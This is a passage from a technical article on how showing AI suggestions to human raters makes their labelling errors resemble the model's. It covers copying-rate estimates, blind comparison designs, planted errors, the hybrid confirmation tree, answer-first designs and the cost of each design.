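| q₁ | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Excess joint error | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.156 |

(The values for $q_1$, excess joint error and the assisted groups' opportunity follow from the study's other percentages.)

Overall accuracy barely changed with either kind of help, but committees corrected about two fifths fewer of the models' mistakes. The correlation between the committees' errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to 0.62 with candidate answers and 0.68 with subtasks. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 on the study's test items, so an assisted committee's errors were about as similar to those of the model that helped it as the errors of another company's model would have been.

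Showing raters alternative answers did little to stop them repeating the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so picking at random would have been right about half the time. Raters couldn't see which answer the model favoured, so presumably its written reasons persuaded them.

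In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after getting insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference label is "not deceptive", and all three blind raters agreed. The candidate list offered "yes" (deceptive), because the report tried to hide the real basis for the trade, and "no", because the report partly disclosed that basis. All three assisted raters answered "yes", although they were less confident than the blind raters.

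Some losses did not come from repeating the model's answer. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different pre-filled fact and reached a different wrong director. These errors lower $q_1$ rather than $q_0$, and a vote may expose them because the raters disagree.

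The effects also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness. On a set of factual questions, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the model that wrote them couldn't search the web. On detailed plans for household robots, blind committees recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for committees shown candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks.

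### Why these differences may not be effects of the help

Shi and colleagues describe their results as comparisons between conditions, "not identified causal effects of assistance". They recruited people for each condition separately, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. For the household robot task, only 11 people gave all the blind ratings, while 43 worked with subtasks. A few unusually careful people in the smaller group could explain some of the difference.

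The study also sorted items by whether the model was right when it answered by itself, not by whether the suggestions shown to raters were right. These would usually match, but they may differ on two datasets where the benchmarked models could search the web and the assisting models couldn't.

Even so, the fall in $q_0$ is probably real, though its exact size is less certain. It was large with both kinds of help, and the DeepMind fact-checking study found a similar fall.

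Shi and colleagues caught two mistakes that would have badly distorted the comparison. Some older ratings had no record of their condition, and the software counted them as blind. This gave blind committees about seven votes per item on the factual questions, compared with about three for assisted committees, and the difference in size made assistance look harmful. On a quiz about cultures, the program that read the answers silently dropped 25.8% of the blind group's responses because of how people had typed them, compared with only 0.08% of the subtask group's. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on the quiz.

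### When AI help made errors less alike

An experiment with medical trainees suggests the opposite. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to judge from CT scans whether a lung nodule was cancerous. Each novice attended a lecture and a workshop, then classified 30 scans. The AI gave a probability of cancer, outlined the nodule and listed its measurements. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

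The researchers formed simulated committees of three from the people in each condition and compared the accuracy of their majority votes with a benchmark. If the members' accuracies are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

The "dependence penalty" is the amount by which the real committee falls short of this figure.

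| AI help | One person | Majority of three | If independent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, all 30 scans** | | | | |
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| During the 30 scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| **Second experiment, last 15 scans, nobody aided** | | | | |
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 |
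| During the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 |
| Reduced help in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 |

On-screen help cut the penalty by more than half, and people who had help earlier kept a similar advantage after the researchers removed it. This is partly because more accurate people make fewer errors, so they have fewer in common. But the errors of people with earlier help also seem to have become less alike. In the second experiment, voting gave them 68% of the improvement that independent errors would have brought, compared with only 45% for unaided novices.

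This is probably because the novices already shared a mistake and the AI reduced it. Committees without AI called 41.5% of the harmless nodules cancerous. With the AI on screen, this fell to 13.2%, although committees also missed more cancers (21.6% instead of 17.5%). Raters' errors can therefore become more like the model's but less like each other's if the model reduces a mistake the raters shared. Excess joint error can't show whether raters' errors have become less alike, because it compares raters with the model, not with one another.

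The novices also copied much less than the raters in some labelling studies. In the first experiment, those who had the AI only during the scans were right on 66.7% of the judgments where it was wrong. They therefore copied its mistakes at most a third of the time, and probably less, because they would have made some of the same errors without it. They could see the scan throughout, they knew the AI could be wrong, and the best 3% won a prize.

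He and colleagues report that every difference in the penalty is statistically significant, but they tested this on 5,000 rounds of simulated committees drawn from the same people and the same few scans, and almost any difference becomes significant with enough simulated rounds. The halved penalties are large enough to take seriously, but the slight increases after AI-aided workshops could easily depend on which scans the researchers chose.

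### Shared model errors that didn't reach the crowd

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for copied mistakes on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

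Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts shortly before the launch with its forecasts in February 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' answers, but it had also moved toward the truth, as we'd expect when news arrives. After adjusting for the movement toward the truth, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way toward the models' answers (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%).

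This makes heavy copying by that crowd unlikely, but it is little evidence about raters. Nobody showed the forecasters a model's answer, and the study has no data on who consulted one. The model forecasts came from models queried in 2025, which people in early 2023 couldn't have used. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and the site's median barely changes if a minority copies. An effect of the size Spiro estimated would have been statistically significant only 23% of the time.

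The study also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes" on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics is very few, but it makes sense that models trained on human writing would pick up human mistakes. This is one reason why excess joint error was already about 0.09 among blind raters in the eight-dataset study. A high value among assisted raters therefore shows copying only if blind raters have a lower value on the same items.

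### Setting up a blind comparison group

A developer with a project already running can hide the suggestion on a random selection of items and compare $q_0$ with and without it. This takes little extra work, but each rater then switches between the two conditions, and what they learn from suggestions may carry over to the items without them. In the second cancer experiment, help with the first 15 scans raised unaided accuracy on the next 15 by about ten points. A safer design randomly assigns raters to a blind group or an assisted one and gives both groups the same items. Differences between individual raters then affect the comparison more, so each group needs many raters.

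Comparing people with their own earlier answers is less reliable. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 of a point, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of looking twice, because no group rated twice without AI.

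Dong and colleagues' study also shows why people should write reference answers without seeing the model's output. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the team used the experts' blind ratings as the reference instead, the improvement shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10.

The developer should also record the exact suggestion shown for each label and collect the same number of labels per item in both groups. With several labels per item, they can also calculate the dependence penalty and see whether suggestions add or remove a shared mistake.

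### Estimating the copying rate

In the simple copying model, a rater can correct a wrong suggestion only by not copying it. So $q_0$ among assisted raters is $(1-c)$ times $q_0$ among blind raters, where $c$ is the copying rate. Rearranging gives

$$c = 1 - \frac{q_0(\text{assisted})}{q_0(\text{blind})}$$

A fall from 60% to 45% means a copying rate of 25%.

This only works with individual labels, because voting exaggerates the change. With two possible labels and equally hard items, a committee of five is right 68% of the time when its members are each right 60% of the time, and 41% of the time when they are each right 45% of the time. From the committee figures, the formula gives a copying rate of 40% instead of 25%. For the same reason, the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% among committees in the eight-dataset study doesn't mean that raters copied 44% of the time.

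Items that the model gets right give a separate estimate. There, copying turns some of the raters' mistakes into correct labels, so

$$c = \frac{q_1(\text{assisted}) - q_1(\text{blind})}{1 - q_1(\text{blind})}$$

If raters copied without thinking, they would copy the model at the same rate whether it was right or wrong. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict had an estimated copying rate of about 27% on items the model got wrong and 51% on items it got right. They could partly tell good verdicts from bad ones, but not well enough to avoid harm. For raters who saw only the evidence, the estimated rates were about zero when the model was wrong and 28% when it was right. This is close to what a developer wants, since raters picked up correct answers without picking up wrong ones.

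Hidden chatbot use among the blind raters would make the estimated copying rate too low.

### How many items the test needs

We can estimate $q_0$ only from items that the model gets wrong, so the test needs many more items than a simple comparison of accuracy would. The table assumes that the blind group's $q_0$ is 60% and that each group gives one label per item, with all labels independent. It uses the usual formula for comparing two percentages, with a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

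| q₀ falls from 60% to | Copying rate | Model-wrong items per group | Total items if the model errs on 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 42 | 350 |
| 45% | 25% | 173 | 1,442 |
| 52.5% | 12.5% | 686 | 5,717 |

The totals in the last column are enough if both groups label the same items. If each item goes to only one group, the developer needs twice as many items.

Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other, so these numbers need to be larger. *Bias in the Loop* estimated from earlier annotations that its experiment would need 1.25 times as many labels as a simple formula would give. The same allowance here would raise 173 to about 216 and the total to about 1,800 items. The right allowance for another project depends on how much its raters differ and how many items each one labels.

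A test of this size can detect copying but can't measure the rate precisely. If the model got 173 items wrong in each group and the estimated copying rate is 25%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. To narrow the interval to about eight points either way, the developer needs roughly 640 such items per group.

Every item also needs a trustworthy reference answer, which may cost more than the ratings. A developer who already has reference answers could leave out most of the items that the model gets right, but raters who notice the higher error rate might then trust the model less than they would in normal work. Dropping even half of those items would raise the error rate among the answers shown from 12% to about 21%.

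### Planting wrong suggestions

A developer can instead quickly create as many wrong suggestions as the test needs by replacing some correct ones, but it is hard to make them resemble the model's real mistakes. Raters in *Bias in the Loop* caught typing errors far more often than broken labelling rules, so planting only typing errors would overstate how carefully raters check. In the teaching-video study, experts flagged 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

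Real mistakes also tend to be on items that people find hard, while planted mistakes can be on easy ones, so a test with planted mistakes will usually make $q_0$ look too high. The blind group should label the same items so that the comparison at least accounts for their difficulty.

Some answers planted as errors turn out not to be wrong. Dong and colleagues, for example, planted 34 scores and later rejected eight as invalid. This problem is most likely on subjective tasks, where a different answer may be defensible.

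Planting errors also means misleading the raters. The experts in the video study knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered any scores. Raters who find out may become suspicious of every suggestion. A few early errors may not have this effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, people whose first three suggestions were all wrong treated the next seven much like people whose first three were all right. However, four of those seven were also wrong, so both groups had the chance to notice errors.

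If raters accept a planted answer, the developer has to keep the resulting label out of the training data. Instead of inventing mistakes, the developer can ask the model the same question many times and plant a wrong answer it gave, along with its reasoning. Such an answer should be more convincing than an invented one, though it may still be easier to spot than the mistakes the model makes every time.

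## Collecting human and model judgments separately and combining them afterwards

A developer can use a model's judgment without showing it to raters. The raters and the model label each item separately, and the developer combines their labels afterwards. The raters' errors then stay as independent of each other as in ordinary blind labelling. The model's mistakes can still reach the final label, and how often they do depends on how much weight the developer gives the model.

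### Two people and a model

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple way to combine separate human and AI judgments, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$, and all errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

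- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability $p_H\,p_{AI}$.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability $p_H^2(1-p_{AI})$.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability $(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$.

The tree's accuracy is the sum:

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H^2(1-p_{AI}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

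With $p_H = 0.75$ and $p_{AI} = 0.88$, the tree's accuracy is 0.66 + 0.0675 + 0.165, or about 89.3%. The first person and the AI disagree on 31% of items, so the tree needs an average of 1.31 human labels per item. A majority of three blind raters would be right 84.4% of the time and would need an average of 2.38 labels per item, even if the third rater labelled only the items on which the first two disagreed.

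Another way to describe the tree is that the AI's answer stands unless two people in a row reject it. People therefore improve on the AI when they jointly correct its mistakes more often than they jointly overrule its right answers. With independent errors, this happens when

$$\frac{p_{AI}}{1-p_{AI}} < \left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2$$

For raters who are 75% accurate, the right side is 9, so the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is less than 90% accurate. If the AI is 88% accurate, the raters add just over one percentage point of accuracy.

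### The tree compared with AI advice

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and deciding whether a book review was positive. For each case, they calculated what the tree would have produced with every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided. They compared these results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

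The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). In four of them, the interval for the difference included zero. Some of the studies also tested advice with an explanation. The tree did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three.

The tree had one advantage in the comparison because it used more human work, needing a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, while advice always took one person. The researchers also assembled the tree from recorded answers, so the tie-breakers didn't know anyone had disagreed. A rater who knows an item is disputed might look harder or try to guess what the model answered. A labelling project can avoid this by mixing disputed items into the ordinary queue.

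The tree's advantage over advice also depends on who breaks the ties. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of people, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how accurate the first person was. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse. A project with a few excellent raters should therefore save them for breaking ties.

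### What happens when the model is wrong

On the cases that the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. On the cases that the AI got right, it was about 10 points more accurate than advised people.

Both differences come from how each method settles a disagreement between a person and the AI.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | AI right | AI wrong |
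|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Tie-breaker chooses the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| Advised person ends with the right answer | 34% | 80% |

Advised people usually kept their own answer, which protected them from wrong advice but also made them ignore a lot of correct advice. About 34 of 100 cases produced a disagreement. Tie-breakers would settle about 21 of those correctly, and advised people would settle 17 or 18. The tree does better on average because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

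However, a developer who always sided with the AI would also settle 21 of the 34 correctly. On these averages, the tree beats advice mainly because it gives the AI more weight, rather than because tie-breakers are good at spotting its mistakes. The results in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), are consistent with this. The tree beat a majority of three people on six datasets by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

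Shared errors help explain this. Suppose raters who are right 75% of the time elsewhere are right on only 60% of the items that the model gets wrong. Two of them will then both reject a wrong answer just 36% of the time, and the tree's accuracy in the example falls from 89.3% to 86.8%, below the model's 88%. So the case for the tree over the model alone is much weaker than the case for the tree over advice. Berger and colleagues' argument for the tree over the model alone rests largely on the legal and ethical reasons for having a person approve each decision.

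Advised people can also be more accurate than the tree if they use the advice well. Their formula is the tree's formula with the tie-breaker's accuracy replaced by two rates, how often people adopt correct advice that contradicts them and how often they reject wrong advice. In the example with 75% and 88%, people who rejected 80% of wrong advice would have to adopt 73% of correct advice to match the tree, whereas people in the ten datasets adopted 34%.

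For training data, the pattern of the remaining errors also matters. In the earlier example, the model's only mistake is to prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones. On those comparisons, five raters who saw its suggestions chose correctly 27.5% of the time, while the tree would be right 56% of the time and five blind raters 89.6%. The tree's labels would favor the correct answer only slightly, so the reward model would learn only a weak preference for it.

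Raters who secretly consult a chatbot are a particular problem for the tree because it accepts any answer on which the first rater and the model agree, without a further check. If both raters copied the same model on a third of items, the tree would correct only 25% of the model's mistakes instead of 56%.

### Answering first and seeing the suggestion afterwards

A labelling tool can ask for the rater's own answer, then show the model's answer and let the rater revise theirs. Only the first answer is a blind label. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing" design because it makes people think about a question before they accept a suggestion.

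Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

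| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Under the simple copying model, people copied about 84% of the AI's mistakes when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 45% with the forcing designs. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the items the AI got wrong than people without AI, and overall accuracy didn't improve. The forcing results pool all three designs, which didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show how well answering first works by itself. The designs that helped most when the AI was wrong were also the ones people liked least, so raters may resist them.

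Experts who answered before seeing an AI's suggestions hardly used them. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. They had disagreed with the AI on far more answers than that, and the 70 changes were about 5% of those disagreements.

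| | AI shown from the start | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Agreement between radiologists (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Only 7% of the findings were present, so even careless answers would score well, and small differences in accuracy can matter. But with only 19 people, those differences could easily be due to chance. The extra step added no measurable time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual radiologists varied widely.

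The order also mattered when people judged whether news stories were true. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people made these judgments after seeing an AI's prediction and earlier participants' answers. The AI's prediction influenced people as much as about 6.1 earlier answers did when they saw it before forming a first judgment, and as much as about 3.5 did when they saw it afterwards.

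These results help explain why people given advice in Berger and colleagues' data so often kept their own answers, while raters in many labelling studies relied heavily on copying the model's. In six of the ten datasets, people had judged the same case unaided before seeing the advice. Answering first seems to replace much of the over-reliance with under-reliance, which may not improve the final labels.

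### Keeping both labels

When raters answer before seeing the model's suggestion, the main benefit to a labelling project is their independent first answer, so the developer should save it rather than let the final answer overwrite it. The developer can then count votes among the first answers, combine them with the model's label, and see which suggestions changed raters' answers. Raters who know that a suggestion is coming may put less effort into their first answer, so it is worth comparing those answers with labels from people who never see a suggestion.

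Duolingo, the language-learning company, uses a version of this workflow, described in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators label what a short sentence reveals about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian, and see the model's output only after making their first judgments. A senior expert then reviews random samples and selected disagreements, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it.

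Comparing labels in this way helped to find omissions. The labels in the company's original annotations were usually right, but for most attributes the human annotators had missed a large share of the sentences that should have been labeled, often around half. The model caught some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the order of the steps improved the labels, and with one annotator per language they couldn't measure agreement between raters. Experts had also refined the written guidelines with GPT-4o's help, so annotators who never saw its labels may still have followed some of its tendencies. Only the random checks could catch mistakes that the annotator and the model both made, because reviewing disagreements would miss them.

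### Different suggestions for different raters

A team that wants raters to see suggestions can show each rater a different model's answer. A rater may still copy a model's mistake, but the other raters won't necessarily copy the same one.

In the copying model, when five raters who are 75% accurate and copy half the time all see the same 88% accurate model, their majority is right 89.9% of the time. This rises to 95.3% if each rater sees a different model with the same accuracy and the models' errors are independent. Real models share many mistakes, however. If half of each model's mistakes are on items that all five models get wrong, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, still clearly better than with a single model. Showing raters repeated answers from one model would help much less, since those answers tend to contain the same mistakes.

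Lu and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations of 60 people who judge a story one after another. Some of the simulated people gave the AI too little weight and others too much. Giving each person a separate prediction instead of a shared one raised the accuracy of the crowd's final view from 85% to 99% with a strong AI, and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. But the simulated people could see earlier answers, which raters normally can't, and the simulation assumed that the predictions had independent errors. No experiment seems to have tested varied suggestions with real raters.

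The scheme needs no extra human labels, but it requires several models of similar quality, because a much weaker model would mislead the raters who saw its answers.

A developer with only one good model could show its answer to some raters and not others. In the same example, if two of the five raters see the answer and three label without it, their majority is right on 91.5% of all items and on 70% of the items the model gets wrong. If all five see it, their majority is right on 27.5% of the items the model gets wrong.

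### What the designs cost

The table compares designs for raters who are 75% accurate and a model that is 88% accurate. Raters who see the model's answer copy it half the time. In every design, the developer stops collecting labels once more labels couldn't change the result. The last column assumes that blind raters are right on only 60% of the items that the model gets wrong. This assumption barely changes the number of labels needed.

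| Design | Human labels per item | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| One blind rater | 1 | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| One rater shown the suggestion | 1 | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1.3 | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Majority of three blind raters | 2.4 | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Up to five blind raters, model overruled if four reject it | 2.8 | 94.2% | 90.7% |
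| Majority of five raters shown the suggestion | 3.5 | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Majority of five blind raters | 3.8 | 89.6% | 87.1% |

Requiring four of five raters to reject the model's answer before overruling it gives the best labels in both columns, and it needs fewer human labels than a majority vote of five. The threshold of four follows from the accuracies of the model and the raters. A model that is right 88% of the time gives odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of its answer. A 3–2 vote against that answer gives odds of only 3 to 1, too low to overrule it, but a 4–1 vote gives 27 to 1.

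This design uses the same five raters and the same model as the one where all the raters see the model's suggestion. Keeping the judgments separate lets the developer choose how much weight to give the model's judgment, and change that weight after testing the model on items with known answers. Once raters have seen the suggestion, the developer can't easily separate the model's influence from the raters' own judgment.

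The four-rejections rule has the best average accuracy, but on items that the model gets wrong, it is right 63% of the time if errors are independent, while a plain majority of five blind raters is right 89.6% of the time. If the model's mistakes follow a pattern that a reward model could learn, the plain majority may be worth using despite its lower average accuracy.

Human labels cost about 8.3 cents each in the study of TikTok hate speech. At that rate, labeling 25,000 items would cost roughly $2,700 with the tree, $5,900 with the four-rejections rule and $7,800 with a majority of five blind raters. Running the model adds very little to these costs. Designs that collect labels one at a time take longer, because a tie-breaker can start only after the first rater has finished.

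Sending people only the model's low-confidence items could cost less than any of these, but the tree relies on disagreement, so it works even when the confidence score is uninformative.

### When showing the suggestion is still reasonable

The tree depends on people who can do the task. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A tie-breaker who is right 51% of the time is barely better than chance, and the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%. The tree did 6 points worse than people who saw the AI's label and were told how accurate the AI was. Those people probably also fell well short of 87%, so a developer who doesn't need a person to approve each label would do better to accept the AI's answer.

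Showing suggestions also makes sense when the budget allows only one human label per item and a person has to make the final decision. There is then no set of judgments whose independence the suggestions could reduce, although the rater could still accept some model errors they would otherwise have corrected.

The medical trainees studied by He and colleagues are the best example of suggestions helping a group. If unaided trainees' errors were independent of the AI's, the tree would be about 82.4% accurate and use 1.4 human judgments per scan. A single trainee who had the AI in both the training workshop and the test was about as accurate as that, but committees of three such trainees did much better, reaching 88.8%.

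The workshop seems to have helped the trainees use the AI more selectively. Those who had seen its output during training later rejected 15.5% of its correct answers, compared with 22.8% for trainees who first saw it during the test. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers. A project that has to show suggestions could let new raters study the model's output on practice items before they label real ones.
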